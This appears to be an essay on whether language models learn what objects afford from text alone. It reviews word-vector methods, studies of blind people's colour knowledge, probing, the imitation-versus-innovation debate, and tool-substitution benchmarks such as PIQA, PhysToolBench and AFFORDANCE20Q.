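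Other results were weaker. For *horse*, the method returned *ride*, but "ride horse" was one of the 15 example pairs. It also returned *gallop*, which is something a horse does rather than something a person does with it. For *apple*, the 12 nearest verbs included *install*, *download* and *reboot* but not *eat*, because Wikipedia contains more text about the company than about the fruit. A model that adjusts a word's vector to its context should avoid the mistake with *apple*.

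Fulda and colleagues used a similar method to find objects that a player could pick up or move. They drew a line through the vector space from *forest* to *tree* and checked where each noun fell along it. Small things that people can handle tended to fall towards the *tree* end, and large or abstract things towards the *forest* end. A line from *building* to *brick* also worked reasonably well, so the vectors did contain information about which things people can handle. But a line from *big* to *small*, which seems the natural choice, was useless for finding them.

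In the games, these methods cut the program's choice of verbs from 1,000 to about 30 for each situation. The program scored points in 16 of 50 games, and its best result was 31% of the maximum score. Without the vectors, it scored points in 12 games, and its best result was 4%.

This is good evidence that word patterns contain useful information about actions, but the actions were mostly customary. Fulda and colleagues looked for actions that seem reasonable, not for everything that is physically possible, and gave eating a pencil as an example of a possible action they wanted to exclude. Because the method adds the same vector $\mathbf{a}$ to every noun, it also can't check whether a particular object is stiff or sharp enough. It finds what people typically do with swords, and game designers usually allow those actions.

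### What blind people know about colour

People born blind provide a different test of how much language can teach. They can't see or touch colour, so nearly everything they know about it must come from what others say and from their own reasoning. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But they reasoned much as sighted participants did about whether two things of the same kind would have the same colour. Both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match than two cars. The two groups also drew similar conclusions about objects the researchers had made up, and gave similar explanations.

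Both groups seem to understand why things have the colours they have. A stop sign has to be easy to recognize, so its colour serves its function, whereas a car works equally well in any colour. The answers about made-up objects are the strongest evidence of this understanding, because nobody could have told the participants what colour those were.

In an earlier experiment, Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults about the size, shape, skin texture and colour of animals. Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, although sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions they had heard, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and her co-authors think that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that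 an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is pink.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that people can't understand what they have not perceived. They also suggest an answer to reporting bias, since a learner who knows why things are as they are can fill in facts that nobody mentions. They give less support to the claim that text is enough for a model, because they show that language can make up for one missing sense, and a text-only model lacks all of them. Blind adults have lifted buckets and put on boots, so they learn about colour by adding words to a rich knowledge of solid objects. They can also ask questions when something puzzles them. A text-only model has to learn even about solid objects from words.

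### Objects in the answers of newer models

Newer language models let researchers check Landauer's prediction that sensory input would add little. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared ratings that people had already given to about 4,400 words with the same kinds of ratings from several OpenAI and Google models. Some ratings covered qualities that do not depend directly on the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others covered how strongly people experience the thing through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body, such as the hands, mouth or feet.

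The models' ratings were most similar to people's for qualities that don't depend on the senses, less similar for sensory qualities, and least similar for actions. Models also trained on images came closer to people's visual ratings. The result for actions poses a problem for Landauer, because actions are the area closest to affordances and the models were trained on far more text than his program.

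The ratings do not directly measure knowledge of affordances, though. A person who rates how much she experiences a ball through her feet is describing her own experience. A model could give the wrong rating and still know that people can kick a ball, or even a melon. So the result shows that text records less about what acting on things is like. This may or may not make a model worse at judging what actions are possible.

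Changde Du and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, used choices instead of ratings. They asked a text-based model (a version of ChatGPT) and a vision-language model to pick the odd one out of three objects. The objects came from a set of 1,854, and each model made millions of choices. A program then scored each object on 66 dimensions, searching for scores that would predict these choices. If two objects scored high on the same dimensions, the third would tend to be the odd one out.

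The program found the dimensions without any being specified in advance, yet many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a kind of food. The results also partly matched the dimensions found in people's choices and patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places. The model's choices therefore reflect organized knowledge about objects, and text seems to be enough to produce much of that organization.

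The odd-one-out task limits what this result can show about affordances. Among a hammer, a saw and a shoe, the odd one out is presumably the shoe. But someone who needs to knock in a tent peg should group the shoe with the hammer, since a heavy heel will drive in the peg and a saw won't. Dimensions that predict general similarity capture what things are mostly for, but they can't show whether a model would regroup the objects when the goal changes.

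### Looking inside with a probe

A model's answers may not reveal everything it has learned, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. To look for the property of being able to hold water, a researcher would give the model the names of many objects and record the activations for each as a vector $\mathbf{h}$. She would label every object "holds water" or "does not", and train the probe to predict the label:

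$$P(\text{holds water}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on objects that were not in its training data. If it is right much more often than chance, the activations contain information about which objects can hold water.

Such a success can be misleading. If the training objects include *bucket* and the test objects include *pail*, the probe can succeed merely because the two words have similar vectors. A better test would include rubber boots, which hold water but have little in common with buckets, and colanders, which resemble bowls but leak. Another problem is that a very flexible probe might learn to combine material and shape into an affordance even if the activations represent only material and shape. The researcher would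 then attribute to the model a computation done by the probe.

Even when a probe finds information present in a model's activations, the model may not use it. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can recover a property from a model's activations even when the model does not need that property for its task. For example, when a model is asked whether a boot can carry water, a probe might easily recover the boot's colour from the activations even though the colour has no effect on the answer. The same could be true of the boot's watertightness. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations that encode it and see whether the output changes accordingly.

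In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied two language models, BART and T5, as they processed short texts in which, for example, somebody pours liquids from one beaker into another. Simple probes of the models' activations could recover the current state of the objects, such as whether a given beaker was empty, even when the text had not just stated this. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different state, the models tended to continue the text in ways that fit it. So the models kept track of what had happened to a particular beaker, as well as storing typical facts about beakers, and used that information to generate their next words. A model needs something like this to infer that a boot with a hole in its toe is no longer any good for carrying water.

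Tracking a state is still easier than working out what it permits. In 2019, Maxwell Forbes, Ari Holtzman and Yejin Choi tested whether representations from models of the time, including BERT, connected objects' properties with the actions people can apply to them. They used more than 200,000 human judgments about objects, properties and actions. Someone who hears that people can drive a thing can infer that it probably needs fuel, but Forbes and his colleagues concluded that the representations had learned only associations that people write down explicitly. Those models are very small by current standards, but the experiment tested what supporters of this view most need to show, which is that a model can get from the properties it has learned about in text to a use that the text does not mention.

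## The case that models pass on known uses but do not discover new ones

Supporters of a third view accept that text is full of knowledge about objects and that models absorb much of it, but they add that somebody had to discover this knowledge before anyone could write it down. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, think it is a mistake to debate how intelligent language models are, as if each were an individual thinker. They group the models with writing, print, libraries and internet search as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others have already worked out. Nobody expects a library to find a new use for a teapot, even though it may contain every recorded one.

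### Passing on and finding out

Yiu and colleagues use *imitation* to mean passing knowledge or skill from one agent to another, and *innovation* to mean producing new knowledge or skill through contact with a changing world. They don't treat imitation as a lesser ability, because it saves people from having to rediscover everything for themselves. It also includes much that looks original, such as a model's emails and songs, which draw on patterns in existing ones. But without innovation, people would have nothing new to pass on.

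Passing on known uses and discovering new ones also differ in how mistakes come to light. People can faithfully pass on a belief without checking it against observation, such as the advice to grip a hot pan with a damp cloth. Someone who tries this soon learns that heat passes quickly through damp cloth. Yiu and colleagues describe innovation as a search for truth, in which a learner infers how the world must be from what she observes, and new observations can overturn her conclusions.

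This contrast makes language models useful for studying learning in general. When a student answers an exam question correctly, it is often hard to tell whether she remembered the answer or has an understanding she could apply to new cases. A model has learned only from material that people have produced, so Yiu and colleagues reason that any ability it has can be learned by imitation. An ability that children have and models lack may require contact with the world.

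Yiu and Gopnik predicted that models would know that people bang in nails with a hammer, but would have more trouble finding a replacement for the hammer. They put this view more strongly in the press. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu said models can summarize conventional wisdom but cannot expand or improve on it as a young human can. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* illustrates the claim by imagining a world in which only birds fly. A language model in that world would supposedly never come up with an airplane. Gopnik told Big Think that AI systems would need to experiment actively on the real world.

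### A circle without a compass

Yiu and colleagues tested their prediction with 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. In each problem, participants had a goal but not the usual tool for it, and chose one of three other objects. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025), which later introduced a harder version of the test, gives the example of drawing a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works because one can trace around it, even though it has nothing to do with geometry. The ruler is associated with compasses but is little help in drawing a circle, and the stove is irrelevant.

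The researchers measured imitation by asking which of the same objects would "go best" with the usual tool. Children chose the associated object, such as the ruler, 88.4% of the time, adults 84.9% and GPT-4 83.3%. They measured innovation by asking which object would do the job. Children chose the workable substitute 85.2% of the time, adults 95.7%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, 58.9%. GPT-4 matched objects by association about as well as people did but was worse at choosing a substitute.

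When models failed, they tended to choose the associated object. Asked how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, the models in the first version of the paper chose the coffee lid instead of a plant pot. That version did not include GPT-4. A learner that knew only which words occur together would make the same mistake. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

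GPT-4's score only weakly supports that conclusion. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and GPT-4 found workable substitutes far more often than that. Gjerde and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points while the children trailed the adults by 10.5, and that Yiu and colleagues did not argue from the second gap that children struggle to innovate.

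Choosing one of three objects is also a narrow form of innovation. Yiu and colleagues chose this task because young children find it hard to build tools, but the experiments with pipe cleaners showed that recognizing a suitable tool is much easier than thinking of one. The researchers tested both people and models with questions, so the children answered from what they already knew and did not discover anything by trying the objects out. Their success therefore doesn't show that discovery needs contact with the world, though such contact may be how they learned about round things.

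A second line of research by the same group comes closer to testing discovery. The researchers built a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it, either alone or in combination. Because the machine is new, nobody can have read how it works. Four-year-olds allowed to experiment worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start the machine. The researchers then described the children's observations to several language models, for example that the machine lit up with the blue and red blocks on it, and asked whether the red one was a blicket. The models, including versions of GPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, struggled with these questions.

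This result often fits the cultural-technology view better than the teapot does, but it doesn't show that the models failed because they lacked contact with the world. They had the evidence that the children had gathered, so they failed at drawing conclusions from it. Perhaps children learn more from such evidence because they choose which blocks to try. Or perhaps the models of 2022 and 2023 were poor at reasoning about combinations, which later training could improve without any experiments.

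### Twenty new substitutions

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems so that models could not have seen them in training. They also added a second object that goes with the usual tool but can't replace it. In a problem about carrying water without a glass, the options included a plate, a fork and a swimming cap. Only the cap works, but a model that relies on association should choose the plate or the fork.

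In their first experiment, 100 adults answered about 86% of the problems correctly. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower when it could only name its choice. When the researchers told it to evaluate each object before choosing, it scored 85%. A second experiment, with 296 people, added two versions of the test. One had nine options, including four associated with the usual tool and four that were irrelevant. The other showed the original four options as pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

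| | Four options | Four options, evaluating each first | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | – | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 81.0 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 55.0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 52.3 | 35.3 | – |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 11 | 25 |

At its best, GPT-4o was 2.2 points behind people, or less than half a question out of 20. The nine-option version helps to rule out a shortcut. A model that had only learned to avoid objects associated with the usual tool, and guessed among the rest, would score 50% with four options but 20% with nine. GPT-4o scored 71% with nine, and adding options lowered its score about as much as people's. Using pictures made little difference to people's or GPT-4o's scores, but Claude 3.5's fell by 28 points and recovered only to 59.7% when it evaluated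 each picture first.

The models' written evaluations suggest that GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at working out new uses from an object's properties. GPT-3.5 chose the swimming cap in only one of ten attempts, and in one answer it wrote that the cap is designed to keep water out, not hold it in. That answer included the relevant fact, since material that keeps water out will also keep it in, but GPT-3.5 applied the fact only to the cap's usual job. GPT-4o chose the cap every time and explained that waterproof, flexible material can form a pouch. For sweeping a floor without a broom, GPT-4o always chose a wig, because its strands could work like bristles. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig and wrote that it is not a cleaning tool.

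GPT-3.5's answers illustrate passing on known uses well, but GPT-4o's do not. Gjerde and colleagues take the difference as evidence that newer models can break an object down into properties and work out which ones matter for the task. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its choice. People may not have solved the problems this way either. When asked how they had solved them, 65% said they had visualized the objects, and only 23% said they had reasoned about properties.

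Both GPT models usually failed a problem that most people solved, which was to choose a replacement for a kitchen knife to cut a cucumber into cubes. The intended answer was a ruler, which people chose 80% of the time. The models usually chose a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler is not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that one may need to handle such objects to know that a ruler, though too blunt to cut most things, is thin and hard enough to cut soft food. It would be hard to explain the failure only by how seldom people write about cutting cucumbers with rulers, because they can't have written much about sweeping floors with wigs either. Still, this is one problem out of 20, and a peeler has some merit as an answer because it has a blade.

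Gjerde and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of using a familiar object in an unfamiliar way probably appears many times in models' training text. They also can't rule out that someone had already written about one or more of their 20 substitutions.

### Proposing a use instead of choosing one

A harder test is to require a whole solution. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 1,683 written problems that, like Duncker's candle problem, require the solver to overcome functional fixedness. GPT-4 drafted the problems and made them progressively harder, and people checked them. Each problem lists the available objects and any restrictions, and the solver must write out the steps of a solution or explain why there is none. Of the 1,306 solvable problems, 82% call for an unconventional use, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle.

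GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to 18.9% of the solvable problems and an unworkable one to 37.5%. For example, it proposed lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks. Models also proposed using tools that weren't available or ignored restrictions. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65.1% of the time, while most models were correct between 35% and 42% of the time.

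Much of that gap had little to do with finding new uses. When Tian and colleagues collected several answers per problem from both GPT-4 and people, GPT-4 was slightly more likely than the average person to find a working solution, although more of its solutions were inefficient. People did better overall because GPT-4 rarely recognized that a problem had no solution. By 2023, then, a model could propose workable improvised solutions about as often as an average adult, at least for problems it had helped to write.

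Yiu and colleagues could still claim some support from the kinds of problem on which GPT-4 did well. It beat people on gardening, farming and fishing, where many participants probably had little experience, but lost to them on household problems. A technology that combines many people's specialist knowledge would show this pattern. But we can't tell from this pattern whether GPT-4 recalled the gardening solutions or worked them out from what it knew about gardens.

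### Harder tests for newer models

Researchers have since given models from 2025 and 2026 much stricter tests of substitution, and most scores are lower than GPT-4o's on the 20 problems. In *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model sees a picture of several numbered objects and must give the number of whatever it needs for a task. At the hardest level the usual tool is missing, so the solver has to repurpose or combine other objects, for example by tightening a screw with a coin. Five people scored between 81.7% and 89.1% at this level. OpenAI's o3 scored 49.5%, GPT-5 46.0% and GPT-4o 44.1%.

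People did about equally well on these problems and on Gjerde and colleagues' pictures, but GPT-4o's score was roughly half as high. So its near-human performance on one set of substitutions didn't carry over to another. Trouble identifying objects probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since GPT-4o scored 86% at the easiest level, where the picture includes the usual tool.

Another part of the test offers even stronger support for the view that models repeat known uses. Some pictures show a tool that no longer works, such as a cracked plunger, and the solver has to notice this. People scored at least 90%, while GPT-5 scored 36.8% and o3 22.9%. Models often seem to have chosen the tool for its usual purpose, even though the picture showed that it could no longer be used that way.

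*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested unconventional uses on a much larger scale, with about 14,000 written tasks. Each task describes several objects and their parts, including material, shape and condition, and the model must identify both the right object and the right part, such as the jagged edge of a key for opening a taped box. GPT-5.2 chose the right object 52.1% of the time but got both object and part right only 18.2% of the time. The best of the ten models, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with openly available weights, scored 62.5% and 25.9%. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often tell which object might help but not which part of it to use.

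These scores are hard to interpret because each task has only one accepted answer, and GPT-5.2 generated both the tasks and the answers. Qian and colleagues tried to exclude tasks with an equally good or better alternative, but they relied on a language model to identify them. When tested, GPT-5.2 matched the answers it had generated less than a fifth of the time, which suggests that many tasks have more than one reasonable solution.

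Another of their results supports the same conclusion. A second model rated the feasibility of each proposed action from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2's proposals averaged 4.39 when it chose the accepted object and part, and 4.30 when it chose a different object. The rating model picked the accepted answer in nearly every direct comparison, but its prompt also included a written justification for that answer. The main comparison included no people, so we can't tell how often a sensible adult would choose the accepted part.

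The models did worst on rare uses, as one would expect if they mainly pass on what people already do. But a use counted as rare if GPT-5.2 had listed few similar uses or had judged it unnatural, and the less natural a use is, the easier it is to disagree about whether it is the best one. In a companion test with pictures, however, models were no more accurate on natural substitutions than on unusual ones (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*).

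Both tests provide some evidence about the curiosity that Gopnik thinks AI systems need. In one version of the written test, models had to request each object's description before seeing it. GPT-5.2's score on these tasks fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. It typically answered after two or three turns, and when it chose the wrong object, it had usually never looked at the right one. In the picture test, models could inspect objects and parts more closely before answering. GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects on average and got both the object and the part right 19.2% of the time.

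Inspecting more objects wasn't enough either. Qwen3-VL-32B inspected nearly five objects per task but scored 24.0% overall. In three-quarters of the cases where it chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the right one.

Training helped much more. Qian and colleagues trained a small model with four billion parameters on examples of careful inspection, and then on pairs of good and misleading arguments about what a part could do. Its score for object and part rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, while the average number of turns fell from about 19 to 6. The training tasks used different scenes and objects from the test, so the model can't have memorized the answers. It may partly have learned which kinds of answer tend to score well on the test, because both sets of tasks came from the same collection of uses. But it also seems to have learned to search efficiently for a substitute from worked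 examples, without handling anything.

Low scores on such tests also don't show that innovation is a special weakness. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested conventional tool use, which a cultural technology should pass on best. Models saw a scene such as a workshop and had to choose exactly the proper tools for a job, in the right order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, succeeded on 21.0% of the tasks. The one person who took the test succeeded on 38%, and on 75% of the tasks in areas they knew well. Between 42% and 61% of the models' errors involved replacing the proper tool with one that has a similar function, so if anything the models substituted too readily. Since scores are this low even on conventional jobs, low scores on unconventional ones may reflect crowded pictures and strict marking as much as an inability to find new uses.

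### Refuted, or pushed back

The view has not predicted well how models choose substitutes. GPT-4o nearly matched people on problems designed to mislead a learner that relies on association. The tests with pictures show that this ability is less reliable in models than in people, though the newest models have no published scores on these tests. But unreliable performance does not mean that the ability is absent, as the hook experiments with children also showed.

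Yiu and colleagues can use their own argument about what models reveal to reply that if a model trained on human writing can choose the swimming cap, then choosing a substitute must be learnable by imitation. Innovation would then require something more. This is consistent with what they wrote in 2023, and the title of their paper asks what models cannot do "(yet)". But if every success by a model counts as imitation, no result could show that a model had innovated. To keep the view refutable, its supporters would need to say in advance which tasks no amount of text could prepare a model for.

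Part of the disagreement comes from the word *new*. A five-year-old who thinks of tracing around a teapot has made a discovery because the use is new to her, even though adults have traced around crockery for centuries. By the same standard, GPT-4o innovated when it chose the swimming cap, unless its training text described someone carrying water in one. If a use has to be new to everybody, then the children in the experiment probably didn't innovate either. It would be unfair to apply the easier standard to children and the harder one to models.

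A narrower version of the view is still consistent with these results. A model can combine recorded facts into a use that nobody has recorded, as it may have done with the wig. But it cannot learn from old text a fact that nobody has yet observed, and it cannot find out that its conclusion about a particular ruler and cucumber is wrong unless someone tries the ruler. This is a limit on models' access to new evidence, not on how well they reason about the evidence they have, and it would shrink if a model could run its own trials.

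The blicket machine would test this version better than the teapot would, because researchers can change how the machine works and be sure that no one has described it. Models in the original experiment only read about the children's trials. A fairer test would let a current model choose which blocks to try, then compare its conclusions with those of a model that had only read the results.

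## Do models infer a use from an object's properties or recall it from its name?

Researchers can be sure that no model's training data describes how a new blicket machine works. Tests of affordances seldom have this advantage, because most of them name familiar objects. A model could recall what knives are for or infer it from a thin, hard blade, and either way it will answer that a knife can cut string. Recall and inference will probably also lead to the same answer for any other named object whose uses people have described.

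Asking about unusual uses, such as carrying water in a swimming cap, makes recall less likely, but researchers can rarely check whether a use is absent from a model's training text. Probes can show that a model represents an object's material or shape, but not that it used this information to answer. Mistakes are often more revealing, because a model should confuse objects with similar names if it relies on names, and objects that are built alike if it relies on properties.

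### Tests that name the object

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, asked models to judge several kinds of pairing. Some paired an object with an action, such as boots with lacing up. Others paired an action with a property without naming the object. For example, something that shatters is probably rigid, and something that people pour coffee into probably holds liquid.

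Forbes and his colleagues scored the models with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model accepts most true pairs and few false ones. BERT, the best of the four models, scored 0.88 on pairs of objects and actions but only 0.37 on pairs of actions and properties. The researchers point out that text directly shows which verbs go with which objects, while a reader has to infer which properties go with an action. A model that mostly recalled pairings would score this way.

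The test counted an action as true if it was among the first few that came to people's minds when they saw the object in a photograph, so it covered customary uses and not everything the object affords. A rule that ignored the object and accepted whichever actions were usually right scored 0.82, not far below BERT. On actions and properties, a human expert who answered 50 sampled questions scored 0.40, hardly better than BERT. The expert did about twice as well as BERT only when the researchers gave every action or every property equal weight. Since there were 50 properties, the expert's average across them is based on about one question per property. BERT clearly did worse with properties than with objects, but the experiment doesn't establish how far it was behind people.

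*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests less common uses. Each of its roughly 20,000 questions states a goal and two ways to reach it. One question is whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag and tying it with a rubber band. Another is whether to look for something lost on a carpet by covering the end of the vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or a hair net. When the researchers first asked people to invent tasks, most thought of forks, knives, hammers and drills, so the researchers showed each writer a project from Instructables, a do-it-yourself website, as a reminder that household objects have other uses.

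People chose the right solution 94.9% of the time. RoBERTa, the best model, scored 77.1% after training on more than 16,000 of the questions, and guessing would score 50%. Bisk and colleagues took the gap as a sign that models had not learned enough about the physical world from text alone. But a model could also get many answers right without using the objects' properties. People write about blowing into bags much more than about blowing into tin cans, and in about 60% of the questions the two solutions differ by only a word or two. Bisk and colleagues expected that models trained on large parts of the web might one day beat people, because people had to look up some of the right answers.

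*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) tests models with questions designed to make certain mistakes easier to see. In one, someone on a balcony lets go of a pen, a coin, a pillow and a glass, and the model must say which is most likely to break. Six sets of questions cover the affordances of objects (whether people can stack, roll, grasp or break them) and surfaces (whether things slide or bounce on them). The 2,400 questions in each set use only ten objects or materials, in different combinations and orders.

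This repetition is useful because a glass is equally fragile wherever it appears in the list, so a model that reasons from properties should give the same answer in any order. But the order influenced the answers of the models of the time, which included GPT-2 and BERT. The models also struggled when the researchers changed "most" to "least". A model that only links *glass* with *break* would make this mistake, because the link is just as strong when the question is about what is least likely to break. A model that has learned that pillows don't break could also make the same mistake by mishandling the word "least".

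Larger models did only slightly better. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that a lack of real-world experience limits how well models can reason about physical interactions. However, their largest model had about three billion parameters, so the trend covers only small models.

*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) puts each object in a sentence, because what people can do with an object can depend on the context. For example, a person can roll an apple but not an apple logo. Annotators judged 2,368 objects, each in its sentence, against 15 kinds of action, including lifting, throwing, riding, sitting on, pouring from and writing with.

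Some of the models' mistakes clearly came from words in the objects' names. One model chose "sitting on" as the most likely use for table salt and "looking through" as the most likely use for a window sill, though salt shares almost no properties with a table. Adak and colleagues conclude that language models have a limited ability to reason about uncommon affordances. GPT-3.5 scored 41%, while three people new to the task answered correctly about 88% of the time.

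Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the models' score counts a possible action as correct only if the model rates it above every impossible one. A model that answers only yes or no therefore gets no credit for an object if it wrongly accepts even one of the 15 actions. The scores also combine common and uncommon affordances, so they are weak evidence about the uncommon ones.

These tests are now mostly of historical interest as measures of ability. Adak and colleagues also tried two of the older ones on Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Without special training, it answered 74% of the PIQA questions correctly, close to RoBERTa's score after training on thousands of them. On PROST it scored only 36%, where guessing gives 25%. Training it on the judgments in TEXT2AFFORD raised these scores to 78% and 42%. Today's leading models would very probably do much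 better. But even a perfect score would not show whether a model had inferred the answers or recalled them, because almost all the questions name the objects.

### A game without names

*AFFORDANCE20Q*, by Jiang and colleagues, is a game of Twenty Questions in which the player must find out which of eight candidate affordances a hidden object has without learning its name. A language model acts as referee. It rejects any question about what the object is for or what kind of thing it is, and answers the others from a list of the object's physical properties. Its answers agreed with people's on 93.4% of 300 sampled questions, and most of its errors were about size.

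Jiang and colleagues left out cases where an affordance can't be worked out from an object's material and shape. For instance, a microwave oven heats food because of a part hidden inside it. They made 1,009 games from the remaining 454 objects and 59 affordances.

They also measured how much each question helped. For every candidate affordance, they chose ten typical objects that have it. After each answer they counted how many of the ten still fitted everything the player had learned. If $n_a$ is that number for affordance $a$, the affordance's share of all the remaining objects is

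$$q_a = \frac{n_a}{\sum_{c} n_c}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. If $p_a$ is the share that the affordance had before the question, the information gain of the question is

$$\text{IG} = \sum_a q_a \log_2 \frac{q_a}{p_a}$$

Suppose that the hidden object is a rubber boot and, to keep the numbers small, that there are only four candidates: storing liquid, letting light through, conducting heat and piercing. Each starts with ten objects and therefore a share of 1/4. The player asks whether the object is hollow, and the answer is yes. Say that this leaves eight of the objects that store liquid, four that let light through (such as glass jars), four that conduct heat (such as saucepans) and none that pierce. The shares are now 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Only the first term contributes to the sum, because the middle two shares have not changed and a share of zero adds nothing:

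$$\text{IG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the player asks whether the surface is smooth, and the answer leaves four, two, two and none. This removes half of the remaining objects but leaves the shares unchanged, so the gain is zero. The formula measures how much the shares change, not whether they move towards the right answer. The gain would also have been 0.5 bits if the first question had instead doubled the share for letting light through.

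The table shows how often different players found the right affordance. The number of questions is an average over the games they solved.

| Player | Games solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Program that minimizes uncertainty | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
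| Program that always asks the same 20 questions | 24.8% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8% | 16.9 |

Random guessing would solve 12.5% of the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models, but its success rate was about 18 percentage points lower than people's. The smaller models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, solved between 15% and 27%, so most did about as well as the program that asked the same questions regardless of the candidates.

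The figure for people is approximate because it comes from five students who played 30% of the games. The referee ended a game after rejecting three questions in a row, which happened in 36% of GPT-5 mini's games. Excluding games that ended this way raises its score to 35.8%, but raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's only to 47.5%. Each reply was also limited to 512 tokens, which may have been too few for models that normally reason at length.

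### What the missing name explains

Jiang and colleagues turned 295 of the games into multiple-choice questions that named the object. The models answered 54.6% to 75.6% of these correctly, far more than when they played the same games without the name. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models can answer from the name alone, without exploring the object's properties.

But the difference doesn't show that the models relied on recall, because a model that inferred uses from properties would also do better with the name. The word *knife* gives a model access to everything it has learned about knives, including that they are thin, hard and sharp. The models also didn't have to ask questions in the multiple-choice version. A cleaner comparison would give a model the full list of properties without the name and ask it to choose straight away. If it did as well as with the name, the name itself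 would not matter much.

Removing the name would not prevent recall if the models could guess what the object was. To check this, Jiang and colleagues took 200 solved games from each of four of the models and asked each model to name the hidden object from the questions and answers in its games. The models named it correctly in only 3.5% to 9.2% of these games, so they had usually found the affordance without being able to identify the object.

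This is good evidence against the simplest form of recall, but a model could misidentify the object and still give the right affordance. For example, it could mistake a washbasin for a bowl and recall that bowls hold liquid. It could also match words such as *hollow* and *rigid* directly to a use.

In another check, Jiang and colleagues altered the objects in 30 games, for example by changing a bladed tool's material to something soft and flexible. Another of the eight candidates then became the right answer, and the original answer became a tempting wrong one. The four models tested succeeded in 43 of 120 attempts at the original games and 48 of 120 at the altered ones. They chose the tempting answer only seven times, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made five of those choices.

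These models were evidently responding to the properties they had asked about. But the games did not test whether the models could resist recalling a use from the object's name, because both versions hid the name. A player who learns that something is soft and flexible has little reason to think of a knife. A harder test would be to tell the model that the object is a knife with a soft rubber blade, so that the name suggests one answer and the material another.

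The models' success also varied greatly between affordances. On average, they solved 55.2% of the games in which the answer was conducting heat and 51.4% of those in which it was letting light through. For these, it is often enough to know that the object is metal or transparent. They solved only 10.6% of the games about hanging from above, where a hook, a ring or a strap would each do, and 3.8% of those about sinking in water, which depends on the object's material, whether it is hollow and whether it absorbs water. A model that matches single properties to uses but has trouble combining them would be expected to show this pattern. The commercial models did better than the open ones on affordances that need several properties, so some models may be better at combining them.

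The number of properties can't be the whole explanation. Catching fire depends mainly on the material, yet the models solved only 4.9% of the games about it. Guessing would have solved 12.5%, so the models must have preferred other candidates. Perhaps they favoured answers that sounded like uses, since objects usually burn or sink by accident.

### Poor questions or poor conclusions

A player can fail this game by asking unhelpful questions or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the answers. Only the second is a failure to infer an object's use from its properties.

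Much of the models' trouble came from their questions. They tended to ask about material first and shape later, and the first five or so questions usually helped. After that, the information gain fell towards zero, though many games went on for another ten questions or more. People had a similar problem. By about the tenth question, they had often narrowed the list to two or three candidates, and some said they could not think of a question to separate them. They tended to guess at that point, while the models usually kept asking.

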